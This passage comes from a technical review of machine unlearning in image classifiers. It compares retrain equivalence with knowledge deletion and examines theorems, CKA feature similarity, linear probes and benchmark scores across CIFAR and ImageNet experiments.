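| Forgotten images moved onto the features of retained classes | can be met | can be met | failed |

The last model fails under later training because a new classifier could learn the forgotten class from the retrained model's features but not from the moved ones. The same conflict arises whenever a new classifier can recognise the class from the retrained model's features. A model that always agrees with retraining must then have features that also let a new classifier recognise the class, so it cannot satisfy knowledge deletion.

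The standard therefore depends on the reason for the request. Retraining a face model without a person's photographs is enough if they object to the photographs being used for training, but not if they object to being identified, because the retrained model may still be able to identify them.

### When retraining learns a new feature

Dolgova and colleagues built a small example in which deleting a small part of the data makes the retrained model learn a feature that the original model never had. This conflicts with the natural view of unlearning as subtraction, in which the features that depended on the forget set should weaken and the rest should stay.

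Each example has a label $y$ of 1 or −1, a number $s$, and a scaled copy of a pair $z = (z_1, z_2)$, whose entries are each 1 or −1 at random. The forget set is a share $\varepsilon$ of the data, and $c$ sets the strength of the shortcut.

| Group | Share of data | Label $y$ | Shortcut $s$ | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain set | $1-\varepsilon$ | $z_1 z_2$ | $cy$ | $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,z$ |
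| Forget set | $\varepsilon$ | $-z_1 z_2$ | $cy$ | $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}\,z$ |

The sign of $s$ gives the correct label in both groups, which makes it an easy shortcut. The other signal, the core feature, is whether $z_1$ and $z_2$ have the same sign. This is an XOR pattern, which no linear function of $z_1$ and $z_2$ can compute. The core feature gives the correct label on the retain set and the wrong one on the forget set.

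Writing $\tilde z$ for the scaled pair, the network is

$$f = a s + \tfrac12 (u\cdot\tilde z)^2 - \tfrac12 (v\cdot\tilde z)^2 .$$

Training starts from $a = 0$ and $u = v = (\delta, 0)$, with $\delta$ small and positive. The two squares cancel at the start, so the network outputs zero. If $u$ becomes $(p, q)$ and $v$ becomes $(p, -q)$, the squares together equal $2pq\,\tilde z_1 \tilde z_2$, which is the core feature.

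With a 5% forget set, the retain set pushes the core feature up in proportion to its share of the data times the squared scale of its pairs, which is $0.95 \times 0.05$. The forget set pushes the feature down in proportion to $0.05 \times 0.95$. These effects cancel exactly, so the original model learns only the shortcut, however long it trains.

Deleting the forget set removes the downward push. The retrained model's weights then follow

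$$p = \delta\cosh G, \qquad q = \delta\sinh G, \qquad a = \frac{c}{\varepsilon}\,G,$$

where $G$ grows without limit as training continues. The shortcut weight grows in proportion to $G$, while the core feature grows exponentially in $G$ and eventually overtakes it.

Dolgova and colleagues measure a feature's strength by its variance over the full data. Let $\lambda_s$ be the strength of the shortcut and $\lambda_c$ that of the core feature. In their Theorem 4.1, $\lambda_c$ is zero throughout the original training, and the ratio $\lambda_s/\lambda_c$ tends to zero under retraining. A model that matches the retrained one must therefore learn the core feature, and the shortcut must no longer dominate.

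Theorem 4.2 concerns random labelling, in a version that gives each forget-set example either label with equal probability. The best output for such an example is zero, since neither label is more likely. Starting from the original model, training reaches zero by growing the core feature until it cancels the shortcut on the forget set, which happens when

$$ac = (1-\varepsilon)\,\delta^2\sinh 2G .$$

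The two strengths are $\lambda_s = a^2c^2$ and $\lambda_c = 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta^4\sinh^2 2G$. Substituting the balance condition gives

$$\frac{\lambda_s}{\lambda_c} \to \frac{1-\varepsilon}{2\varepsilon}.$$

Under random labelling, the ratio tends to $0.95/0.10 = 9.5$ for a 5% forget set and 49.5 for a 1% forget set, so the shortcut stays far stronger than the core feature. Training on the retain set at the same time does not change these limits, whatever weight the random labels have in the loss. Under retraining, the ratio tends to zero.

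Gradient ascent can reach the retrained model's ratio, but slowly. Theorem 4.3 assumes that the original and retrained models train for the same time $T$. As $T$ grows, the time that ascent on the forget set needs to bring the original model to that ratio becomes at least a fraction $1-\zeta$ of $T$. The value of $\zeta$ can be arbitrarily small if $\delta$ is small enough or $c$ is large enough. While the core feature is still tiny, ascent lowers the shortcut weight at the same rate that the original training raised it, so reversing that training takes about as long as the training itself.

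These results describe the limit of long training, which for some settings cannot be reached in practice. With $c = 1$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the formulas for retraining imply that the core feature overtakes the shortcut only when the output in favour of the correct label is about 130. The loss on each example is then below $10^{-56}$, and no practical run trains that far.

With a weaker shortcut, $c = 0.1$, the change comes early, at an output of about 0.7. But the forget-set inputs are then about four times as long as the retain-set inputs, so they stand out as unusual. The construction proves that a small deletion can require a new feature, but it doesn't show how often ordinary deletions do.

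To establish retrain equivalence, an auditor therefore has to check whether old features have weakened and also look for features that the retrained model has but the unlearned model lacks.

### When the order of training matters

Retrain equivalence also assumes that the training data determine the retrained model, apart from chance. But many models are trained in stages, each on different data, and the order of the stages affects the result. Yu and colleagues argue that in such cases "local" methods, which use only gradients from the forget set and ignore the order of training, cannot in general achieve retrain equivalence.

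Their proof covers a much simpler model than a neural network, under these conditions:

- The model is a linear regression with more parameters than it needs to fit the data.
- Training has two stages, on datasets A and B drawn from continuous distributions. Each stage minimises the squared error plus a penalty for moving away from the weights of the stage before. One model trains on A and then B, the other on B and then A.
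- Both models unlearn the same forget set by gradient ascent on its squared error, with the same step size.
- The $k$ inputs in the forget set are linearly independent, and the test set contains at least $k$ inputs drawn from a continuous distribution.
- A single retrained model is the target for both.

Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the forget-set inputs, $\eta$ the step size, and $\Delta_t$ the difference between the two models' weights after $t$ steps. The forget-set labels drop out when one update is subtracted from the other, which leaves

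$$\Delta_t = \left(I + \frac{2\eta}{k}X^\top X\right)^{t}\Delta_0 .$$

Unlearning never shrinks this difference, and it enlarges every part of it that lies along the forget-set inputs. If the forget set is one input of length 1 and the step size is 0.05, that part grows by 10% at each step and is 117 times as large after 50 steps. With probability one, the two orders of training leave a nonzero difference along the forget-set inputs before unlearning starts.

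Theorem 3.1 of the paper uses this to show that the distance between the two models' test predictions grows at least exponentially with the number of steps. After enough steps, the predictions are too far apart for both to be within tolerance of the same target, so at least one model must fail.

The long-run part of this result depends heavily on the choice of gradient ascent. Squared error has no upper limit, and any error a model already makes on the forget set also grows exponentially, so even a single model trained in one stage would eventually move far from the retrained one. Order matters more in short runs, because the two models start apart and ascent cannot bring their weights together. But the theorem guarantees failure only after a certain number of steps, so it does not rule out both models passing if unlearning stops early.

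Yu and colleagues used short runs to test five language models from the Llama and Qwen families, with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on the same four datasets: general instructions, facts about fictitious authors, mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. They varied whether the refusals came first, second, third or fourth, and kept the other three datasets in the same order. They then used gradient ascent and two related local methods to make every model unlearn the refusals.

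The models diverged within a few steps. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of refusals by 14.9 when they had come first in training, but by only 2.9 when they had come last. Forgetting was slowest for refusals learned last in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. The order also changed how much accuracy the models lost on mathematics problems, in some cases by more than 20 points.

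These experiments show that the order of stages changes the outcome, but they do not measure how far each model ended up from a retrained one. They also do not rule out using a separate target for each model, which the owner could get by retraining it in its own order without the forget set. A short unlearning run might then match both targets, although the theory gives no reason to expect it.

Yu and colleagues exclude methods that use the retain set, methods that prepare for unlearning during the original training, and certified procedures with stronger access to the data or model. Their argument therefore does not cover NegGrad+, SCRUB and the other methods that train on retained images. It also does not cover image classifiers trained in a single stage. An owner who wants a model trained in stages to meet retrain equivalence should record the order of the stages and repeat it when retraining.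 Knowledge deletion avoids this problem because its test needs no retrained model, but passing that test does not show that the data no longer influences the model.

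## Comparing features with those of the original and retrained models

Comparing a model's features with those of a retrained model is harder than comparing their predictions, because networks that start from different random weights can learn the same distinctions but encode them in different feature dimensions. The tenth number in one model's feature vector need not mean the same as the tenth number in the other's. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this problem by comparing how similar the same images are to one another in each model's features.

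### The formula and what it ignores

Give the same $n$ images to both models. Let $X$ hold the first model's features, with one row per image and one column per feature, and let $Y$ hold the second model's. The two models may have different numbers of features. After subtracting from each column its average over the images, linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

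where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score is 0 if no feature of one model correlates with any feature of the other, and 1 if the two arrangements are the same.

An equivalent form of CKA uses $XX^\top$, the table of inner products between the features of every pair of images. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two models' tables, with each table treated as one long vector.

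Rotating all the features together, shifting them by the same vector, or multiplying them by the same number leaves the score unchanged. Stretching some directions more than others changes the score, even though a linear probe could still recover the same information.

Like the condition for agreement under later training, CKA uses inner products, but it is more lenient because it still equals 1 when one model's features are exactly twice the other's.

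### An example with four images

Suppose that the original model's features for four images form two columns, $a=(1,1,-1,-1)$ and $b=(1,-1,1,-1)$. The first column separates images 1 and 2 from images 3 and 4, and the second separates images 1 and 3 from images 2 and 4. Unlearning removes $b$ and keeps $a$. Since $a\cdot a=b\cdot b=4$ and $a\cdot b=0$,

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{4^2}{\sqrt{4^2+4^2}\times 4}=0.71.$$

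If $b$ had half the amplitude in the original model, $b\cdot b$ would be 1 and the score would be $16/(4\sqrt{17})=0.97$. At a tenth of the amplitude, the score would be 0.99995. The unlearned model has completely lost the distinction in all these cases, but CKA barely falls below 1 when the lost direction is weak.

A drop in CKA can also be mistaken for forgetting. If unlearning halves $b$ and removes nothing, CKA with the original is 0.86, lower than the 0.97 above, but a linear probe can still separate the images perfectly along $b$.

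The number of classes has a similar effect. If we move the features of one class onto the mean of another in a collapsed network with ten equally common classes, no classifier can tell the two apart. Yet CKA with the original, computed over images from all ten classes, is still 0.92. With 100 classes, it is 0.99.

### Which layer, images and reference model to use

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) tested seven unlearning methods on a ResNet-18 that had to forget one CIFAR-10 class. They trained ten models without the class to measure how much retrained models differ from one another by chance, and held back one more as a control.

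At the first three of the four depths compared, even the original model had a CKA of about 0.9 with a retrained one, and only two badly damaged models stood out. The methods differed much more clearly in the features that enter the head.

The choice of images also had a large effect. In the table, CKA is the average similarity to the ten retrained models, and the last column gives a linear probe's accuracy on the forget set. SSD reduces the weights that matter most to the forget set. POUR-P and POUR-D are two versions of a method that works on the features.

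| Model | CKA, forget-set images | CKA, retain-set images | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.580 | 0.916 | 98.20 |
| Retrained (held back) | 0.800 | 0.926 | 45.14 |
| SCRUB | 0.517 | 0.819 | 46.02 |
| SSD | 0.603 | 0.897 | 70.24 |
| POUR-P | 0.627 | 0.915 | 83.38 |
| POUR-D | 0.630 | 0.891 | 70.24 |
| Amnesiac | 0.087 | 0.786 | 74.68 |
| UNSIR | 0.017 | 0.044 | 54.18 |

On retain-set images, pairs of retrained models scored between 0.914 and 0.936. The untouched original also scored in that range, so a tester who used only these images could not tell it from a retrained model. On forget-set images, pairs of retrained models scored between 0.777 and 0.836, and the original scored far below that range.

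Comparing features on forget-set images alone can also miss differences between models. Yong and colleagues prove that two models can have identical outputs but different features. Their construction adds a fixed vector, in a direction that the head ignores, to the features of every forget-set image. CKA centres the features, which removes any shift shared by all the images, so CKA on the forget set alone would be 1 for these two models. The shift would appear only if the tester mixed forget-set and retain-set images.

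The ten retrained models average only about 0.80 with one another on the forget set, so the target for an unlearned model is about 0.80 rather than 1. The original model scores 0.580. SSD closed about a tenth of the gap between those two scores and POUR-D a little under a quarter, while SCRUB ended up farther from the retrained models than the original was. All seven methods fell outside the range of the retrained models on forget-set images, and this held in at least 95% of repetitions when Yong and colleagues resampled which retrained models defined the range.

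Training the ten models took almost an hour on an A100 graphics card, so this calibration takes little compute for small networks. However, all the CIFAR-10 models started from weights trained on CIFAR-100. This shared start may make the retrained models more alike than if each had begun from random weights.

### What else to measure alongside CKA

CKA and the linear probe rank the methods quite differently. POUR-P has nearly the highest similarity to retraining on the forget set, but a probe recovers the class from its features more easily than from those of any other method in the table. SCRUB's probe result is within a point of the retrained model's, while its CKA is lower than the original's. A model can therefore hide the class about as well as retraining does and still arrange its images differently. (Only comparisons within the table are safe here, because the probe result for the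 retrained model is far below the 77% that Gao and colleagues measured with different training.)

For each set of images, Yong and colleagues also compared the direction in which unlearning shifted the original model's mean features with the direction in which retraining shifted them. On forget-set images, SCRUB's shift had a cosine of 0.925 with retraining's, close to the held-back model's 0.956. On retain-set images, the cosine was −0.280, against 0.543 for the held-back model, and in a separate comparison with one retrained model, SCRUB's shift was 4.6 times as long as retraining's. SCRUB moved the forgotten class's features in roughly the right direction but also displaced those of the classes it was meant to leave alone.

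They then split the forget-set features into a part along retraining's shift and a part at right angles to it. Along a single direction, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation. For the original model and both versions of POUR, similarity was lower along retraining's shift than along random directions or the shifts between pairs of retrained models. Their remaining differences from retraining were therefore concentrated where retraining makes its main change. Amnesiac and UNSIR differed from retraining in both parts.

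To check CKA, the researchers repeated the comparison with SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis), which keeps each model's strongest feature directions, finds the best-matching pairs between the two models, and averages their correlations. The pattern across layers was similar, with the clearest differences near the head. But in the last two layers, the held-back retrained model scored lower than it had with CKA, which made the unlearned models look closer to it by comparison. Yong and colleagues prefer CKA because it better identifies the correspondence between networks trained from different starting weights.

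The four-image example suggests another reason for caution with SVCCA. The unlearned model has only one direction, $a$, which matches the original's $a$ perfectly. SVCCA therefore averages over a single pair and equals 1, even though the unlearned model has lost $b$.

### A benchmark on ImageNet-1K

Kim and colleagues made the largest of these comparisons, with nine methods and the same 100 randomly chosen ImageNet-1K classes as in the accuracy results above. They compared the features that enter the head of a ResNet-50 on three other collections of pictures:

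- Office-Home, with about 15,500 pictures of everyday objects in 65 classes.
- CUB, with 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species.
- DomainNet-126, with photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches in 126 classes.

On each collection, they measured CKA with the retrained model. They also ran the nearest-neighbour test described earlier, classifying a fifth of the pictures using the features of the rest.

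They summarise the results in three scores. AGL covers the outputs. It is the accuracy score from the earlier comparison with last-layer training: 1 minus the accuracy gap to the retrained model, multiplied over the four sets of images. AGR covers the features:

$$\mathrm{AGR}=(1-G)\times \mathrm{CKA},$$

where $G$ is the gap in nearest-neighbour accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models, and both $G$ and CKA are averages over the three collections. The third score, H-LR, is the harmonic mean of the other two. All three equal 1 for a model that matches the retrained one.

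| Model | Nearest-neighbour accuracy, Office-Home (%) | CKA with retrained model | AGL | AGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.3 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Retrained | 77.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuning | 78.4 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Gradient ascent | 29.7 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Random labels | 44.0 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| SalUn | 38.5 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Pseudo-labels | 80.3 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
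| DUCK | 79.8 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 75.8 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| SCAR | 78.0 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| SCRUB | 74.7 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

SCAR resembles DUCK, but it uses a distance that accounts for how each class's features spread. Kim and colleagues do not report AGL or AGR for the original model, so those two entries were calculated separately, using the formulas and measurements they published.

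None of the nine methods produced features closer to the retrained model's than to the original's. Gradient ascent, random labelling and SalUn left features that resembled neither model's and were much less useful. On the bird photographs, their nearest-neighbour accuracy was between 8% and 11%, compared with 43.4% for the original model and 36.9% for the retrained model.

Similarity to the original model is weaker evidence of failed unlearning than it seems, because every unlearned model starts from the original's weights. It therefore shares chance effects of the original's training that the retrained model lacks, and could stay closer to the original even if it kept no trace of the forgotten classes. A better comparison would include a second model trained on all the data from different starting weights, or several retrained models. The benchmark's tables list the retrained model at 100%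 similarity because they compare it with itself, and they give no score for two separate retraining runs. It is therefore unclear how far the best methods' scores of 0.86 or 0.87 are from the score another retraining run would get.

### A high AGR does not require forgetting

The original model's AGR can be worked out in a few steps. Its nearest-neighbour accuracy differs from the retrained model's by 3.0, 6.5 and 2.0 points on the three collections, which is 3.8 points on average. Its CKA with the retrained model averages 0.846. The score is therefore

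$$(1-0.038)\times 0.846=0.81.$$

A model that has forgotten nothing thus scores above contrastive unlearning (0.78) and only slightly below DUCK, the best method (0.85). Much of a good AGR comes from the similarity between the original and retrained models before any unlearning.

H-LR gives the untouched original model a low score because its AGL is only 0.05. But if editing the head alone raised the AGL to 0.94, the level pseudo-labelling reaches, H-LR would be about 0.87. The model would then rank third among the methods in the table, behind DUCK (0.90) and pseudo-labelling (0.89), even though its features had not changed.

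The benchmark's results for newer architectures are similar. Fine-tuning on the retain set had the highest AGR for ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T (0.88 and 0.89), yet the fine-tuned models still classified 79.4% and 63.4% of the forget-set images correctly. Multiplying the published averages gives slightly lower AGR scores for both, but fine-tuning still ranks first.

Anyone who reimplements the benchmark should use the standard CKA formula. The equation printed in the paper would not generally give 1 for identical features, although the paper's results do. One of its tables also lists SCAR's AGR as 0.94, but the AGR formula and another table give 0.64.

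### A harder choice of classes

On ImageNet-1K, the original model and a model retrained without 100 random classes already had a CKA of about 0.88. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because training on the other 900 classes produces similar features. A test that starts so close to its target cannot separate good methods from bad ones very well.

Their harder test removes the ImageNet-1K classes most similar to those of another dataset. They average the features of each class in both datasets, rank the ImageNet-1K classes by cosine similarity, and forget the top 100. Forgetting the classes closest to CUB, for instance, removes most of the images from which a retrained model would learn about birds. They then measure CKA and nearest-neighbour accuracy only on the dataset used to choose the classes.

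The table compares the tests, each with 100 forgotten classes. As before, the original's AGR is a calculation from the published measurements.

| Classes forgotten | CKA, original with retrained | AGR, original | AGR, pseudo-labels | AGR, DUCK | AGR, contrastive unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Closest to Office-Home | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
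| Closest to CUB | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Closest to DomainNet-126 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

DUCK beats the original model by 0.03 in the random test and by 0.15 in the bird test, so the harder choice separates the two better. It works less well with DomainNet-126, where the retrained model's nearest-neighbour accuracy is only 3.4 points below the original's.

The bird test also shows a failure of pseudo-labelling that ImageNet-1K accuracy misses. When the forget set grew to the 300 classes closest to CUB, the pseudo-labelling model's four ImageNet-1K accuracies were within about one point of the retrained model's on average. But it kept most of the original model's ability to tell birds apart, classifying 35.8% of the bird photographs correctly, compared with 43.4% for the original and 14.0% for the retrained model.

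Contrastive unlearning appears to collapse in two of the harder tests, more likely because of poor settings than because of the choice of classes. The unlearned model's CKA with the retrained model was 0.10 after forgetting the 100 classes closest to Office-Home, but 0.85 after forgetting the closest 200, which should have been at least as hard. Kim and colleagues tuned each method on random classes and reused those settings for these tests.

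Their explanation for SCRUB's failures also fits only some of the results. They blame its loss, which has no upper limit and can make training unstable and destroy the features. That is plausible in the harder tests, where SCRUB's retain accuracy fell below 4% with 100 forgotten classes. With 300 random classes, however, SCRUB kept 80.9% retain accuracy and an average CKA of 0.81 with the retrained model. Its combined score fell to 0.33 in that run because it forgot too little, still classifying 55.6% of the forget-set images correctly.

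### When good outputs come with different features

An unlearned model may not need features like those of a retrained model to have good output behaviour. In *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers*, Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026) compared features layer by layer in ViT-Small and Swin-Tiny, two networks that process images as patches. They trained the networks on CIFAR-100 and removed 3,000 individual examples in three batches, ordered from the least to the most memorised.

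The success score multiplies the closeness of the unlearned and retrained models' accuracies on the forget, retain and test sets, so 1 is a perfect match. NegGrad+ raised this score from the original model's 0.619 to 0.931 in ViT-Small, and from 0.670 to 0.975 in Swin-Tiny. The original, unlearned and retrained models remained very similar in their early layers and differed mostly in the later blocks. Yet the unlearned models' features were not consistently closer to the retrained model's than the original model's features were.

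Zhao and colleagues conclude that unlearning can succeed without producing the features that retraining would. This is true if success means matching the retrained model's predictions, but it doesn't follow if the owner needs the unlearned and retrained models to keep agreeing when both are trained further.

The experiment is also a weak test of whether a network has forgotten a class, because the 3,000 examples were 6% of the training images and the retrained networks still classified about 70% of them correctly. As with a single deleted example, CKA may be too coarse to show whether unlearning moved the features in the right direction.

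### Separating missing features from surplus ones

CKA gives the same score whichever model comes first, so it cannot show whether the unlearned model lacks features that the retrained model has or keeps features that the retrained model lacks. Dolgova and colleagues built a measure that distinguishes these two cases.

They start with a set of models for each procedure, such as 20 retrained models and 20 models unlearned by the same method. From each model they take the main directions in which its centred features vary over a shared set of images. Each direction has a response pattern (one number per image) and a strength. They then group similar patterns from the retrained models and treat each group as one feature $t$, with an average pattern and an average strength $w_t$.

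Next, they look for the best match to each retrained feature among all the unlearned models. Let $\rho_t$ be the highest absolute correlation they find, and $\gamma$ the correlation that counts as a full match. The share of retrained features that the unlearned models lack, weighted by strength, is

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_t w_t^2 d_t^2}{\sum_t w_t^2}},\qquad d_t=\sqrt{1-\min\left(1,\frac{\rho_t}{\gamma}\right)^2}.$$

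This is the score for missing features. Swapping the two sets of models gives the score for surplus features. A two-way score combines them, measuring surplus features relative to the total strength of the retrained models' features.

Applied to single models with the directions from the four-image example, the measure distinguishes cases that CKA confuses.

| Retrained model | Unlearned model | CKA | Missing | Surplus |
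|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | $a$ | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| $a$ | $a$ and $b$ | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| $a$ and half of $b$ | $a$ | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0 |
| $a$ and $b$ | $a$ and half of $b$ | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |

The loss of the weak direction is easier to see here: the score is 0.24, where 0 would mean no loss. Halving $b$ instead of removing it does not change the score, because the measure ignores differences in strength between matching patterns.

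Dolgova and colleagues applied it to eight unlearning methods in their CIFAR-100 experiment. The original and retrained models each had features that the other lacked, in similar amounts, so retraining had added features as well as dropped some, as in their theoretical example. After NegGrad+, missing features made up most of the mismatch, which suggests that the method suppressed too much.

Good accuracy was again a poor guide to the features. The Representation Unlearning method came closest to the retrained model's accuracies, with 2.8% forget accuracy and test accuracy within 0.2 points, but it had the largest two-way mismatch on the forget set. Influence unlearning, which estimates the forget set's effect on the weights and subtracts it, left the features close to the original's and forget accuracy at 100%.

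The score for missing features shares a weakness with AGR. On photographs of flowers, the untouched original had the best score (0.049), while the unlearned models ranged from 0.050 to 0.160. The original scores well because it still has nearly everything that the retrained model has, and only the surplus score can show what it should have dropped. A higher score for missing features is still a useful warning that unlearning has damaged features that retraining would keep, and Dolgova and colleagues found that higher scores went with worse results on a later flower-recognition task.

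The measure takes a lot of compute because it needs a set of retrained models and repeated runs of each unlearning method. It may also overcount recovered features, because a feature counts as recovered if it appears in any one of the 20 unlearned models.

### Reading high and low scores

A CKA score means little without two others for the same layer and images. The score between the original and retrained models is the starting point, and the score between two separate retraining runs is a realistic target. If these two scores are almost equal, the tester cannot tell from these images whether unlearning worked and should choose images closer to the forgotten classes.

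| CKA with the original | CKA with the retrained model | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | No better than the original's | Unlearning changed the features little | A control model with only its head edited |
| High | High | The original and retrained models may already agree on these images | Images from the forgotten classes or similar ones |
| Low | Low | Damage, or a different arrangement of the images | Retain accuracy and nearest-neighbour accuracy on new data |
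| Lower than with the retrained model | Within the range of retraining runs | No difference from retraining that CKA can detect | A linear probe, and missing and surplus features |

Even the best result does not establish knowledge deletion, since the retrained model may itself fail that standard.

When retraining takes too much compute, Kim and colleagues suggest using CKA with the original model as a rough substitute. A score near 1 can indicate that the features have barely changed, but a low score is not evidence that unlearning succeeded. When they added increasing amounts of random noise during pseudo-labelling, similarity to the original model eventually collapsed, along with similarity to the retrained model and nearest-neighbour accuracy.

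## Testing whether a new classifier can recognise the forgotten classes

Even a good CKA score leaves open whether someone could train a new classifier to recognise a forgotten class. A linear probe tests this directly:

1. Freeze the unlearned model's feature extractor, including its normalisation layers, and discard the head.
2. Compute the features of the training images in both the forget set and the retain set, and pair them with their true labels.
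3. Train a new linear head, starting from random weights, to tell all the classes apart.
4. Measure its accuracy on held-out images, separately for the forgotten and the retained classes.
5. Repeat the test with the same settings on the original and retrained models.

The result depends on how the tester trains the new head. Jeon and colleagues trained new heads on a random 2% of CIFAR-10, about 1,000 images, with roughly 100 from the forgotten class. The new head recognised at most 41% of the forgotten class's test images from the retrained model's features, but more than 82% from the features of models unlearned with random labelling or SalUn. With the full training set, Gao and colleagues had measured 77% for the retrained model and 92% after unlearning. The two experiments used separately trained networks, but the smaller sample seems to widen the gap considerably. This is probably because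 a new head can learn a class from a few examples when its features form a compact group, but needs many more when they are scattered.

### Probe results for unlearned models

The table gives the linear probe's accuracy, in percent, on held-out images from the forgotten classes, as measured by Gao and colleagues. The number after each dataset's name is the number of classes forgotten.

| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 | CIFAR-10, 3 | CIFAR-100, 1 | CIFAR-100, 10 | Tiny-ImageNet, 1 | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 |
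|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.02 | 94.00 | 75.00 | 75.90 | 60.80 | 66.08 |
| Retrained | 77.35 | 67.33 | 85.20 | 60.94 | 46.40 | 30.36 |
| NegGrad+ | 67.09 | 73.91 | 67.20 | 62.32 | 58.00 | 54.68 |
| SCRUB | 74.79 | 78.23 | 72.40 | 66.92 | 56.00 | 56.90 |
| UNSIR | 85.29 | 70.59 | 73.60 | 67.64 | 61.20 | 61.10 |
| Random labels | 92.49 | 90.25 | 79.00 | 72.08 | 58.00 | 57.82 |
| SalUn | 92.57 | 89.63 | 77.80 | 72.66 | 55.60 | 56.52 |

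Judged by raw probe accuracy, all five methods fail to delete knowledge of a single CIFAR-10 class, because the probe still scores above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Probe accuracy is about 15 points higher after random labelling or SalUn than after retraining. With SCRUB it is 2.6 points lower than after retraining, a small difference given that the retrained results had a standard deviation of 4.55 points between classes. With NegGrad+ it is 10 points lower, which is too low for retrain equivalence but still far above the 10% that would indicate knowledge deletion.

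These conclusions do not hold for larger forget sets. When three CIFAR-10 classes are to be forgotten, every method leaves them easier to recognise than retraining does, by 3 points for UNSIR and 23 for random labelling. With 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes, the excess is at least 24 points for all five methods. NegGrad+ does best there, but it closes only about a third of the gap between the original model and the retrained one.

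Auditors cannot use the probe to judge the methods on a single CIFAR-100 class, because even the original model scores below the retrained one. Before using a probe to test for retrain equivalence, they should check that the original model scores clearly above the retrained one.

### The nearest-class-centre rule

The nearest-centre rule from neural collapse offers a simpler test that needs no training. The tester computes every class mean from training images, including those of the forgotten classes. The rule is itself a linear head, because the nearest mean $\mu_k$ is the one with the highest score

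$$\mu_k\cdot h(x)-\tfrac12\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2 .$$

The weights are the class means, and the bias is calculated from their lengths. The rule therefore works best when each class forms a compact group, while a trained probe can also give more weight to the directions that separate the classes. Gao and colleagues ran both tests on the networks that were meant to forget one CIFAR-10 class.

| Model | Linear probe (%) | Nearest class centre (%) |
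|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.02 | 93.99 |
| Retrained | 77.35 | 47.06 |
| NegGrad+ | 67.09 | 52.00 |
| SCRUB | 74.79 | 55.30 |
| UNSIR | 85.29 | 62.72 |
| Random labels | 92.49 | 80.25 |
| SalUn | 92.57 | 93.70 |

NegGrad+ and SCRUB score below the retrained model on the linear probe but 5 and 8 points above it on the nearest-centre rule. Their features seem slightly less useful to a trained head, but the forgotten images still sit closer together than they do after retraining. Neither method has reproduced the retrained model's features, although SCRUB would seem close on the linear probe alone.

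The nearest-centre rule can also recognise more of a forgotten class than the trained probe. With one forgotten Tiny-ImageNet class, it recognised 71.20% of the class's test images from the retrained model's features, against 46.40% for the probe, and lost only about two points on the retained classes. Training the probe therefore missed a much better linear head for that class. Training minimises the loss over all 200 classes, which does not guarantee the best result on any one of them. Because knowledge deletion concerns every possible new classifier, the auditor should report the highest accuracy from any of the tests.

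Inspecting the nearest images by eye is quicker than training a new classifier but gives weaker evidence. Lee and colleagues gave several ImageNet-1K networks a picture of a Rottweiler, one of 100 forgotten classes, and looked up the images with the most similar features. After unlearning with DELETE, which trains a model to match its own earlier outputs with the forgotten classes masked out, the five closest images were the same as the original model's but in a different order, which suggests that the features had not changed. But the retrained model's closest match was also a Rottweiler, so a match from the same class does not show that unlearning failed.

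### The Knowledge Retention score

Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *ESC*, introduced knowledge deletion as a goal and turned the linear probe into a benchmark for it, the Knowledge Retention (KR) score. A new head trains on all the training data, and the tester records its accuracy $A_f$ on the forgotten classes and $A_r$ on the retained ones. The supplement to *ESC* (2025) specifies ten passes through the data by stochastic gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 64. It combines the two accuracies, in percent, as a harmonic mean:

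$$\mathrm{HM}=\frac{2\,(100-A_f)\,A_r}{(100-A_f)+A_r}.$$

The harmonic mean of $100-A_f$ and $A_r$ is 0 both for a perfect classifier that has forgotten nothing and for one that gets every image wrong. An ordinary average would be 50 in both cases.

The table shows results on held-out images for a vision transformer that had to forget ten CIFAR-100 classes. Each pair lists forget accuracy, then retain accuracy, in percent. Layer attack unlearning trains the model to misclassify altered features of the forget set while keeping its decisions on the other classes.

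| Model | Its own head | New head | HM with new head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.30 / 93.12 | 91.70 / 91.83 | 15.22 |
| Retrained | 0.00 / 93.16 | 71.20 / 91.90 | 43.86 |
| Layer attack unlearning | 0.00 / 93.13 | 91.70 / 91.83 | 15.22 |
| Gradient ascent | 42.60 / 64.30 | 88.20 / 91.41 | 20.90 |
| Random labels | 13.60 / 23.46 | 10.80 / 16.47 | 27.81 |

Layer attack unlearning is almost indistinguishable from retraining when it keeps its own head, but with a new head it matches the original model to the last digit, as it would if the feature extractor had never changed. A new head also raises the gradient ascent model's retain accuracy from 64.30% to 91.41%, so most of the damage from gradient ascent was in the old head.

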